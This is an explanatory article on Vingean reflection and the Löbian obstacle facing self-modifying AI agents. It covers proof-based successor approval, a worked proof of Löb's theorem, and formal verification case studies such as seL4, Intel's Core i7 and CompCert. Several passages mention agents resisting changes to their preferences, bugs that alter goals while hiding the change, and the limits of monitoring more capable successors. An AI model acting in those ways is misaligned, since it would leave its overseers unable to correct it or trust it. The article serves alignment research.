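# Vingean reflection: formal reasoning about an agent's self-modifications and successors

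## Why an agent must trust successors it cannot predict

Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent more capable than the reasoner, so the reasoner cannot work out the agent's exact actions in advance. It matters most for an AI system that can rewrite its own program or build another system to take over its work. Such a system must decide whether to run a more capable replacement. It cannot decide by working through every action the replacement might take, since the replacement is worth having only because it will find actions that the present system would miss.

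When an agent builds a separate machine or edits its own code, researchers call it the parent and the resulting agent the successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff introduced the labels A1 for the parent and A0 for the successor in a 2013 paper, and also named the Vingean principle. The principle requires the parent to approve the successor by abstract reasoning, without computing the successor's actions beforehand.

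Self-improvement is the main case, but there are others. Kumar (2017), in slides on formal methods and AI, adds an agent that must rely on a more powerful peer. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, adds an agent deciding whether to think for another minute. This agent cannot list the thoughts it would have in that minute without already having them.

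### Vinge's remark and the chess machine

The name honours Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. He never wrote the sequel that his early story "Bookworm, Run!" called for, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A writer who wants to show a character's brilliant plan, rather than just say the character is brilliant, has to think of the plan.

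Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down once such minds exist. Arbital disputes this conclusion, which would leave the field nothing to study. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves. If they could have, they could have played at its level by making those moves themselves. But they knew how the program searched through possible continuations and scored positions, so they had good reason to conclude that its moves would tend towards a won game.

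Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer, unable to tell which is best, gives each a probability of 5 per cent. Now imagine a second player that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities the observer would give for Deep Blue. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random player. An unlikely move by Deep Blue also suggests that the move has a strength the observer overlooked, while an unlikely move by the random player is probably just a bad one.

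So an observer's beliefs about where a capable agent will end up can contain information that is missing from the observer's beliefs about the agent's next step. This is possible only because the observer has limited computing power. With enough computing power, the observer could follow every line of play to the end and derive the forecast of the result from the forecasts of the moves. The observer's condition is called logical uncertainty, which means uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows.

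The chess example has limits. In a game as small as noughts and crosses, the best play is common knowledge, so no machine can surprise anyone by playing better. Deep Blue is also an easier case than the one a self-improving agent faces, because its board was fixed, victory was exactly defined, and people wrote its search procedure. None of these conditions holds for a successor acting in the wider world. The chess example therefore supports the idea that justified trust is possible, but it does not show how to achieve it.

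### How much rests on the first approval

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that the parent's reasoning matters because of how superintelligence might arrive. People may never specify a superintelligent system directly, but may instead specify a generally intelligent system that goes on to build or become one. The final system's behaviour would then depend on how correctly the original system reasoned about its own modifications.

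Soares and Fallenstein grant that a perfect reasoner would also reason well about its successors. They argue that the problem still deserves special attention because people who design reasoning methods make mistakes. Reasoning about successors is an unusually hard use of those methods, and mistakes in it are unusually serious. They compare verifying that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement with verifying an artificial general who must run a whole war. Existing techniques might work for the drone, but the general has far more freedom to invent strategies that nobody listed in advance.

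A mistake in approving one successor can carry over to later generations. Suppose A1 tests candidate designs with a proof checker and approves a successor whose own checker accepts one invalid rule of inference. That successor then uses the faulty checker to judge the third generation. It can approve a design that A1 would have rejected, while making no error by its own standard. If the new design has a slightly altered goal or a second invalid rule, the third generation will use that to judge the fourth. Greater ability is little protection, since a stronger search is more likely to find a design that exploits the flaw. Soares and Fallenstein cite an evolutionary program that was meant to make an oscillator but instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

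A successor can discover and fix some faults, such as a slow sorting routine or a wrong belief about chemistry. A fault in its goal or its standard for approving successors is harder to fix, because the agent would judge any proposed repair by that same goal or standard. Even a small risk of such a fault accumulates over a long chain of successors. If each approval independently has a 1 per cent chance of letting one in, the chance that a hundred approvals let in none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

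All this assumes that nobody outside the chain corrects it. Soares and Fallenstein hope that somebody could, and they treat the design of agents that accept correction as a separate research problem, because an agent by default has reason to stop its programmers from changing its preferences. Human review between generations would make the outcome depend less on A1, but the Vingean principle would still apply, because the reviewers too would be approving a system whose actions they could not predict.

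The argument also assumes that the parent writes its own goals into the successor and judges the result by them. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent systems would tend to do this, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the agent still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised the claim for agents that act to collect reward. They found self-modification harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of the change and evaluates them with its current utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. An agent that used its future utility function instead would favour changing that function to give every outcome the maximum score.

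### Why the parent cannot work out every reply

The standard theory of rational choice handles this decision badly. An expected-utility maximiser weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Where one decision leads to another, the usual method is backward induction: solve the last decision first and then step back to the one before. For a parent that is thinking of building A0, the method gives

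value of building A0 = Σₒ P(o) × maxₐ U(o, a)

Here o is an observation A0 might receive, P(o) is its probability, and maxₐ U(o, a) is the expected utility of the best action after it. To compute the last term, the parent has to find A0's best action for every possible observation. An observation of k bits can take 2ᵏ forms. Ten bits give a manageable 1,024 cases, but 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of plain text, give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, many more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

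Backward induction has a problem besides the amount of computation it requires. A parent that somehow finished the calculation would have a complete table of best replies, and it could act on that table without building a successor. As Soares and Fallenstein put it, a successor whose actions the parent can check in every scenario is in no way smarter than the parent. Backward induction therefore assumes there is no gap in ability between the two, although that gap is what made the decision difficult.

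Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, point out that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general-purpose agent, similarly assumes that its future versions will choose the actions that maximise expected utility. They start instead from a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which an agent's later versions are part of its environment. The agent then has to convince itself that they will behave well, as it would for any other machine, and it can evaluate a complete change of architecture with the same tools as making no change.

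In many settings, a defender of expected utility can fairly answer that it is an idealisation, which nobody proposes to run on a real computer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, defends idealised models on those grounds. It also warns that the feature that makes a model intractable sometimes makes it too unlike the thing being studied, and Vingean reflection looks like a clear example. Standard Bayesian probability gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal Bayesian who knows a program's code also knows what the program will do with any given input, and therefore gains nothing from a smarter successor.

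MIRI's *New report*, the 2015 announcement of a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on Vingean reflection, draws the same conclusion about expected-utility maximisation. It recommends studying agents that reason about their successors by formal proof, because this is the best available formal model of abstract reasoning, though it concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour on proofs alone. In 2026, Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposed that programs which modify themselves be required to supply a proof with each modification.

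### Two registers, and actions inside quantifiers

A toy problem shows what an abstract approval looks like. Two registers, memory cells that each hold one whole number, start at 0. The goal, G, is for them to end up holding two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. Achieving G pays $20. If no agent changes the registers, they stay at 0 and the payoff is $0. This is the null outcome, written ∅. Any other outcome costs $1,000.

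The solution is 2 and 6, in either order. This is easy to find, so the example requires us to pretend that A1 has not found it. A1 can either leave the registers alone or build A0 and give it access to them. If A0 writes a correct pair with probability p and a wrong one otherwise, building it yields 20p − 1000(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only when p is above 1000/1020, or about 98 per cent.

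A1 could find the pair 2 and 6 for itself and confirm that A0 will write it, but that would break the Vingean principle. The alternative is to prove a general statement:

for all numbers m and n, if A0 writes m and n, then m + n = 8 and m × n = 12.

"For all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) are quantifiers. The statement covers whatever A0 does without specifying which numbers those will be. Tiling agents approve successors of their own design, so that the design can repeat indefinitely. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, the principle means in the theory of these agents that an agent may refer to its successor's particular actions only inside quantifiers.

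A1 could prove this by reading A0's program. If the program adds and multiplies its two candidate numbers, and writes them only if the sum is 8 and the product is 12, A1 can follow the steps. Few interesting goals can be checked by so short a calculation, so A0 will generally need an argument that its action achieves the goal. The cleanest model of a conclusive argument is a formal proof, so suppose A0 writes m and n only after finding a proof that they satisfy G. A1 can now show from the program that a proof exists for every pair A0 might write. To conclude that every such pair satisfies G, A1 must also show that what A0 proves is true.

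Fallenstein and Soares work through the general case, where the successor receives an observation o and has a default action d(o) to fall back on. Write π(o) for the action it actually takes. Inspection of the code establishes that, for every o, the successor either takes the default or has a proof that its chosen action has at least as much expected utility. If everything provable in the successor's theory is true, then

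∀o: EU(o, π(o)) ≥ EU(o, d(o)),

where EU stands for expected utility. One statement deals with all 2ᵏ observations, and the parent has not computed π(o) for any of them.

According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a parent that delegates to a successor must affirm in advance that any verdict the successor might reach about an action is correct. The paper contrasts this with the lighter task of accepting another agent's verdict on a single action.

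The parent must also establish facts about its environment. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) requires the parent to prove that the successor's default is at least as good as its own, and that building the successor will install the intended program. He first requires installation to succeed with probability 1, then allows for cosmic rays, hardware failures and interference from other agents. In that case, the parent may build the successor if the average outcome over failed and successful installations is at least as good as its own default. This average values a successful installation only at what the successor's default would achieve.

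That last condition can rule out a successor over even a tiny risk of a botched installation. Suppose both agents leave the registers alone by default, and a botched installation scrambles the registers with probability f. The average is then −1000f, which is below the parent's $0 for any f above zero, so the parent cannot approve the successor this way. If A1 could prove the stronger claim that an intact A0 will earn the $20, it could accept any f up to about 2 per cent.

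### From proof to truth

Examining the remaining step, from "A0 has a proof" to "the numbers are right", requires some logic. A formal theory T is a set of axioms together with mechanical rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof in T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A computer can check the list without using the meanings of the sentences. The notation T ⊢ φ means that T proves the sentence φ.

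The usual example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a theory of the whole numbers. It has a symbol 0 and a symbol S for "the number after", so that 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Two of its axioms, x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, since S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0. Other axioms cover multiplication and induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and Sn has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

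PA's sentences concern numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that they can also express facts about proofs. Each symbol gets a code, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The sentence 0 = 0 then becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, which is encoded as the single number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 recovers the sequence. A proof is a sequence of sentences, so it gets a number in the same way. Whether one number codes a proof of the sentence coded by another is then a question of arithmetic. The expression □φ abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of φ".

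The sentence □φ means that φ is provable in the theory under discussion, which differs from φ itself. If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation that PA can reproduce. A1 needs the reverse step, from □φ to φ. The soundness schema consists of the sentences "if □φ, then φ", one for each φ.

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Soundness is the stronger property, and a theory T that proved its own soundness schema, "if T proves φ, then φ", would also prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Soares show this by substituting 0 = 1 for φ, which gives "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T also proves that 0 does not equal 1, it proves that T does not prove 0 = 1.

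Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. A consistent theory with mechanically checkable axioms and enough arithmetic to encode its own proofs cannot prove its own consistency. So PA, if consistent, cannot prove every instance of its own soundness schema.

A parent needs more than consistency from its successor's theory, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. One example is PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, the enlarged theory is consistent too, since deriving a contradiction from the new axiom would amount to proving PA's consistency in PA, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. But the new axiom is then false, and an agent that relied on this theory would be certain that PA proves 0 = 1.

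In 1955 Martin Löb proved a sharper result, now called Löb's theorem: if T proves "if □φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. For example, if PA is consistent, it does not prove that the numbers 1 and 1 have sum 8 and product 12. By Löb's theorem, it therefore does not prove "if PA proves this claim, then the claim is true" either. A1 needs the corresponding conditional for every pair of numbers that A0 might write. The Löbian obstacle is that A1 cannot prove all of these conditionals directly when both agents reason in PA.

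## Formal verification as the model of high-confidence reasoning

The Löbian obstacle itself affects only agents that rely on proof, but Benja Fallenstein doubts that using probabilities would make the problem go away. In MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), she calls an agent that must prove each action good a toy model, since any practical AI will be uncertain about many things and will have to use probabilities. But she says arguments much like Löb's also limit simple kinds of probabilistic reasoning about oneself.

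Another reason to study proof is reliability. Soares and Fallenstein point out that engineers often use formal logic when they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software. An agent could likewise use something like formal verification for dangerous self-modifications and less formal reasoning for the rest.

### How small the risk per modification must be

If each approval is ten times safer but the chain is ten times longer, the overall risk stays about the same. With 1,000 independent modifications, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the agent's goal intact, the chance that all succeed is about 37 per cent, as it was for a hundred approvals at a 1 per cent risk. If the risk is one in a million each time, the chance rises to about 99.9 per cent. In general, if each of n modifications has a risk ε, the probability that all succeed is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nε) when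 ε is small. Fallenstein has billions of rewrites in mind. For a billion of them to succeed with 99 per cent probability, ε has to be about one in 100 billion.

Failures may not be independent, but this matters little when ε, the risk per modification, is small enough. The chance of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the separate risks, however the failures are related. If ε is one in a million, the chance of any failure over 1,000 modifications is therefore at most 0.1 per cent. If ε is 0.1 per cent, the sum is 100 per cent, so this limit is uninformative and the actual chance depends on how the failures are related. For example, it is only 0.1 per cent if a single shared fault either ruins every modification or ruins none.

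Proof makes the risks of error in an agent's successive approvals depend on one another. If 1,000 approvals rest on the same axioms and proof checker, a flaw in either could undermine them all, but if both are sound, every theorem is true. The agent therefore takes the risk in its axioms and checker once, rather than at each step.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested using martingales instead. A martingale is a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 measures how sound an agent is, with 0 meaning permanent failure. If no modification lowers the score on average, an agent that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99 per cent chance of never reaching 0. This is because the average stays at 0.99 or above and no score exceeds 1, so at most 1 per cent of the probability can end up at 0. Individual steps can then be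 risky if a chance of improvement balances the risk. Fallenstein told MIRI that this is a more flexible version of the same requirement, and that the agent would still need extremely high confidence on most steps. The martingale condition also doesn't provide a way to show that a particular rewrite meets it.

Experiments could not easily justify high confidence in an agent's rewrite of itself. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million independent trials without a failure. An early rewrite also has to keep working after the agent has become far more capable, in conditions that nobody can yet reproduce.

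### What it means to verify a program

Verifying a program requires a specification, which defines in logic what the program must do, and a model of the machine, which defines the effect of each instruction. The verifier then proves that every run the model allows meets the specification, and a computer checks the proof.

The two-register problem, in which A0 checks that a pair has sum 8 and product 12 before writing it, shows how each part can go wrong. It is easy to prove that A0 writes only correct pairs if the model lets registers hold whole numbers of any size. But suppose the real machine has eight-bit registers, which count only to 255 and then start again from 0. The numbers 66 and 198 add up to 264, which the machine records as 8, and their product is 13,068, which it records as 12. A0 could write this pair and lose $1,000, although the proof contains no mistake. A model of eight-bit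 registers would expose the fault, because the proof would fail. It would not help if the specification itself were wrong, for example if it said 8 where the goal called for 9.

Soares and Fallenstein cite two defence standards that asked for arguments of this kind. The highest class in the US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1985 required a formal specification of a system's design and a formal demonstration that the design fitted the security policy, though not a proof about the code. The UK Ministry of Defence's Interim Defence Standard 00-55 of 1991 required formal methods for safety-critical software in defence equipment. In civil aviation, formal analysis is optional. DO-333, a supplement to the software standard DO-178C, lets manufacturers use it in place of some tests and reviews.

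### Intel's processor and the seL4 kernel

*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how proof replaced most of the testing of the Core i7's execution cluster. This component carries out the computations for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the elementary steps into which the processor breaks its instructions. Engineers usually validate such a component by coverage-driven testing, in which they list the interesting cases and run random inputs until they have hit nearly all of them. They cannot try every input, because a single instruction with two 80-bit operands has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, and a simulation of the whole chip ran at two or three cycles a second, compared with 2.66 billion for the finished processor.

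The team instead used symbolic simulation. While an ordinary simulation puts a 0 or a 1 on each wire, a symbolic one puts variables on the inputs and works out a formula for when each wire carries a 1, so one run can cover every input. For each microinstruction, the team proved that the result would match the specification if the surrounding circuit behaved as assumed. The team proved its assumptions about the cluster's internal state separately, using an invariant with about 800 parts. An invariant is a condition that holds after start-up and that every later step preserves. The team also turned its assumptions about what lay outside the cluster into automatic checks and ran them during simulations of the whole chip, which showed that many of these assumptions needed refining.

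The team kept some early testing but dropped coverage-driven testing. The work took about twenty person-years, roughly what a testing team would have needed. Three bugs reached the manufactured chip, the fewest for any of its clusters, and tests of the simulated chip caught two more that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues traced two of these five to verification work that was running late, and three to incorrect specifications. In one case, the circuit design and the specification had both inherited material from an earlier processor and both lacked an intended change, so the proof correctly showed that they agreed.

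The seL4 kernel is a well-known example of formally verified software. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can do with memory and hardware. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the group verified 7,500. People wrote the 200,000-line proof by hand, and a computer checked it. The whole project, including design and new research tools, took about 25 person-years.

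A self-modifying agent would also have to repeat the work of verification after each change. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, reports that re-verifying seL4 after one feature was added took about a person-year. He cites a 1979 critique by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, who saw no reason to expect that verifying a modified program would be easier than verifying the original.

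seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the kernel's guarantee depends on. The hardware must work as the model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code, on ARM processors, and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. Devices that write to memory directly must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, which leaves out timing. On some processors a further automatic proof covers the compiled code, so users there need not trust the compiler. No version of the proof protects against a cosmic ray that changes a bit in memory.

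### Where verified systems still failed

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source program prescribes. By Donaldson's figures, it needed more than five lines of proof for every line of compiler. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah tested it alongside ordinary compilers, using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs across the compilers. Early versions of CompCert also produced wrong code, because of faults in the front end, which the proof did not yet cover. The group also found an error in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted the 16-bit limit on one field of an instruction, so CompCert could generate a number too large to fit. This is the same kind of mistake as the one with the eight-bit registers, although here the next tool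 in the chain rejected the faulty code.

The study is also strong evidence for verification. Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, but not in those of CompCert. After repairs to CompCert's front end, about six processor-years of testing found no further case of it producing wrong code.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several networked computers. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the layer that connected the verified code to the operating system and network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

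A specification can also leave out a requirement that nobody has thought of yet. For example, a proof that a circuit computes the right answer does not rule out leaks of secret data. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) describes comprehensive verification of execution engines as standard practice in virtually all Intel Core projects over two decades. The later discovery of the Spectre and Meltdown vulnerabilities, which let one program obtain another's secrets through side effects of the processor's work, prompted Intel to look for leaks. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) did so with symbolic simulation and found previously unknown potential leaks in the execution cluster.

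An approved successor could fail because its specification might not express what its designers want, its model might omit something relevant, or its hardware might break. Omissions in the model are more dangerous when the agent is capable, because it searches for unusual ways to reach its goal. Soares and Fallenstein note that the evolutionary program that turned a circuit board into a radio would not have found that trick in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. A proof based on such a simulation would not have accounted for the radio either.

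### Whether proof is the right standard

Fallenstein told MIRI that an agent should prove how its program would behave on an ideal computer, then use probability and error correction to deal with the real one. She expects the agent to prove theorems about all its own parts, but not about external objects such as chairs. For an image-recognition algorithm, the agent might prove only that the algorithm finishes within a certain number of steps, or that the algorithm works under assumptions that experience supports. The agent can recover from misrecognising an image, but it may not recover from a mistake in the code that checks whether future rewrites keep its goal, which is where she thinks proof is needed.

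In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano thinks researchers should talk about an AI approving "tens" of changes at most, rather than billions, because ten successive improvements of 30 per cent multiply its capability at designing AI by more than 13, which makes the earlier work obsolete. If each change is 99.9 per cent reliable, ten independent changes all succeed about 99 per cent of the time. He adds that the failures of related changes are highly correlated, so splitting a change into many small ones does not multiply its risk.

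Christiano also thinks that ordinary empirical methods can give fairly high confidence. He worries most about bugs that would leave a program working almost exactly as intended but change its goals and lead it to hide the change. He expects this kind of bug to be much easier to avoid than bugs in general. Earlier versions of a system can also monitor later ones. This safeguard is weakest where the Vingean principle applies most strongly, because an overseer may not understand what a much more capable successor is doing.

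The number of changes matters less if better reasoners make the later ones more safely. If the first modification has a 1 per cent risk, the next 0.1 per cent, the next 0.01 per cent and so on, the total risk stays below 1.2 per cent however long the chain becomes. Christiano's position depends on something like this, since an AI that has made its designers' work obsolete can still keep changing. Fallenstein's argument is strongest if the risk per change stays roughly constant and nobody can correct a failure later. Neither has evidence about which case is realistic.

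In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proof called "Guaranteed Safe AI". Their framework combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a checkable certificate that an AI system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it does not, relative to the world model. Andrew Dickson replied the same year that a proof about the physical world is only as reliable as its premises, and that people lack the models and measurements needed for strong guarantees about anything as complicated as the human body.

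Supporters can answer that a proof at least makes its premises explicit. seL4's developers defend their assumptions on this ground, since a few small items are much easier to inspect than thousands of lines of code. But the seL4 list is short because the kernel has a narrow job. A model of everything a powerful AI might affect would be very long, and its errors would be much harder to find. Dickson's objection therefore counts heavily against guarantees about outcomes in the world, but less against Fallenstein's narrower proposal to prove that the program that approves rewrites meets its specification.

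### What AI-written proofs changed

In a 2013 interview with Fallenstein for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scaled badly and took too much human labour. She answered that future AIs would be able to do the work, partly because they would not tire of turning an intuition into a long chain of boring lemmas. By late 2026, her prediction had largely come true for the labour of writing proofs.

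According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), formal verification has traditionally required 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code, and years of expert effort for large projects. Donaldson says the frontier models of late 2025 brought a sudden, large improvement. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). That is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but the comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because seL4's proof covers everything its C code is supposed to do and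 not only selected security properties.

Language models also helped verify other kinds of code that autumn. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, described how experts used frontier models to produce a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program running on common x86 processors. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) covers more than thirty algorithms from the scientific literature, which language models verified under human review.

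Specifications remain the weak point. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person directed a group of AI provers through 2,087 recorded changes in 37 days, and the checker let no incorrect proof through. The errors were in the statements to prove and in the design, where that person spent all their attention. A checker can reject a bad proof from an untrusted model, but it cannot detect that a theorem is the wrong one to prove. Donaldson's project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models. Its specification is unusually clean because a model's next output is a definite mathematical function of its parameters and the text so far. A proof that the software computes this function correctly would not show whether the model gives good answers.

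Amin has built a small working example of proof-checked self-modification. Her system lets a program change the interpreter that runs it, but only with a machine-checked proof that the change extends the language without altering what existing expressions mean. It accepts a change that makes the expression (2 3 4), which previously had no meaning, evaluate to 24, the product of the three numbers, but rejects one that would double every numerical result.

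These proofs all rely on a checker outside the program or circuit being verified. The researchers who verified seL4 could reason about what its code does with memory because the kernel has no beliefs whose truth they had to consider. A1, however, has to approve an agent that will itself act on proofs, including proofs about the agents it builds. Making proofs easier to produce does not overcome the Löbian obstacle, because the proof A1 needs does not exist in its theory.

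## Agents that act only on proofs, and the Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe the obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), using simple agents. Each agent has a theory T, a goal G, a set of possible acts, and a criterion of action, the condition it must establish before it acts. The basic model has no probabilities, only whether T proves a statement and whether an outcome achieves G.

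In the two-register problem, A0 writes a pair of numbers only if T proves that the pair achieves G. A1 builds A0 only if T proves that doing so leads to either G or ∅, the null outcome in which both registers stay at 0. A1's criterion is looser because A0 might search for a proof and find none. A1 can't rule that out without solving the problem itself, but it can try to show that nothing worse than ∅ will happen. An agent A2 that builds A1 would use the same criterion as A1, and so on up the chain.

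### The parent's argument, line by line

Write C(m, n) for the statement "m + n = 8 and m × n = 12", so that C(2, 6) is true and C(1, 1) is false. The natural argument for building A0 has five lines:

1. For all m and n, if A0 writes m and n, then □C(m, n).
2. For all m and n, if □C(m, n), then C(m, n).
3. So for all m and n, if A0 writes m and n, then C(m, n), which means that G holds.
4. If A0 writes nothing, the registers stay at 0, which is ∅.
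5. So building A0 leads to G or ∅.

A1 gets line 1 by inspecting A0's program and line 4 from a description of the registers. Lines 3 and 5 are simple logic. The difficulty is line 2, which goes from "A0 proved it" to "it is true". Fallenstein told MIRI that this step seems perfectly reasonable. The AI's programmers trust proofs in T, or they would have chosen another theory, so it is odd that the AI cannot trust them too.

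For the registers, line 2 depends on whether T is consistent. Suppose A0 has a proof of C(m, n) but the pair is wrong. The sum and product can be calculated in T, so T also proves that C(m, n) is false, which makes T inconsistent. A1 can carry out this reasoning in T, so it could prove line 2 if it could prove that T is consistent. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out proving this in T.

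For some other goals, even a proof of consistency would not be enough. If A0 may run a program only after proving that it eventually stops, a consistent but unsound theory might prove this of a program that never stops.

### A proof of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem covers goals of every kind and shows exactly which instances of line 2 A1 can use. It states that if T proves □φ → φ (where the arrow means "if … then"), then T already proves φ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, stresses that the condition concerns what a theory can prove about itself, not what people believe about it from outside.

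The proof uses three facts about provability. Löb simplified them from conditions that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had introduced in 1939, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*.

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because T can check a given proof.
- T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ. Putting the two proofs together and adding one step gives a proof of ψ.
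- T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first fact again, but now as a theorem of T.

The proof also needs a sentence L that is equivalent to "□L → φ". L can refer to itself by containing instructions for constructing L, since a sentence cannot contain a copy of itself. Let F(x) be the formula "if T proves the sentence that results from putting the number x into the formula with code x, then φ". Let f be the code of F, and let L be F(f), which is "if T proves the sentence that results from putting f into the formula with code f, then φ". The formula with code f is F, so the sentence that results is F(f), which is L itself.

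Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ). L is equivalent to the part in brackets.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). T has just proved line 1, so it can prove that line 1 is provable.
3. □L → □(□L → φ). Anyone with a proof of L could combine it with the proof of line 1 to get a proof of □L → φ.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). Combining that proof with a proof of □L would give a proof of φ.
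5. □L → □□L. This is the third fact about provability.
6. □L → □φ. Line 4 needed both □L and □□L, but line 5 supplies □□L whenever □L holds.
7. □L → φ. This follows from line 6 and the supposition that □φ → φ.
8. L. Line 7 is the sentence to which L is equivalent.
9. □L. T has now proved L, so it can prove that L is provable.
10. φ. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for any φ, including false ones. The assumption that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" enters only at line 7, and the proof of φ then takes three more lines. If φ is 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

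This blocks A1. If A1 could prove line 2 of its argument in T, T would also prove C(1, 1), and A0, which acts on whatever T proves, could write 1 and 1 and lose $1,000. So if T is consistent, A1 cannot prove line 2.

A1 can prove the instance for 2 and 6 only because it can prove C(2, 6) directly. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer," but an agent that follows the Vingean principle needs that trust beforehand.

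Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* explains how T's axioms can allow □φ to hold without φ. The axioms of arithmetic describe the ordinary whole numbers, but they also fit structures that contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. In such a structure, the number that "codes a proof" of φ might be one of the extras and stand for a proof with infinitely many steps, which no one could use. T cannot exclude these structures, so it cannot in general derive φ from □φ.

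Sometimes a theory can prove □φ → φ because a proof of φ would make φ true. Levine describes two programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would cause both to do so, and PA can verify this from their code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that they cooperate. A1 cannot use this reasoning, since a proof that 1 and 1 add up to 8 would not change their sum.

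Real agents can search only for proofs up to some length, but this limit does not avoid the problem in practice. For a fixed limit of k symbols, PA can prove that if φ has a proof that short, then φ is true, because PA can check every string of up to k symbols. However, the number of strings grows exponentially with k, and going through everything A0 might prove is the kind of prediction that the Vingean principle rules out. Levine also describes Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and lists exactly how much extra proof length it requires as an open problem.

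The Löbian obstacle is a different problem from undecidability, although recent papers on self-improving AI discuss the two together. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) adapts this kind of result to an agent and its proposed modification. But A1 doesn't have to judge every program, because it can choose a successor that is easy to analyse. The Löbian obstacle arises even when A0 is an exact copy whose code A1 understands completely.

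### Each generation needs a weaker theory

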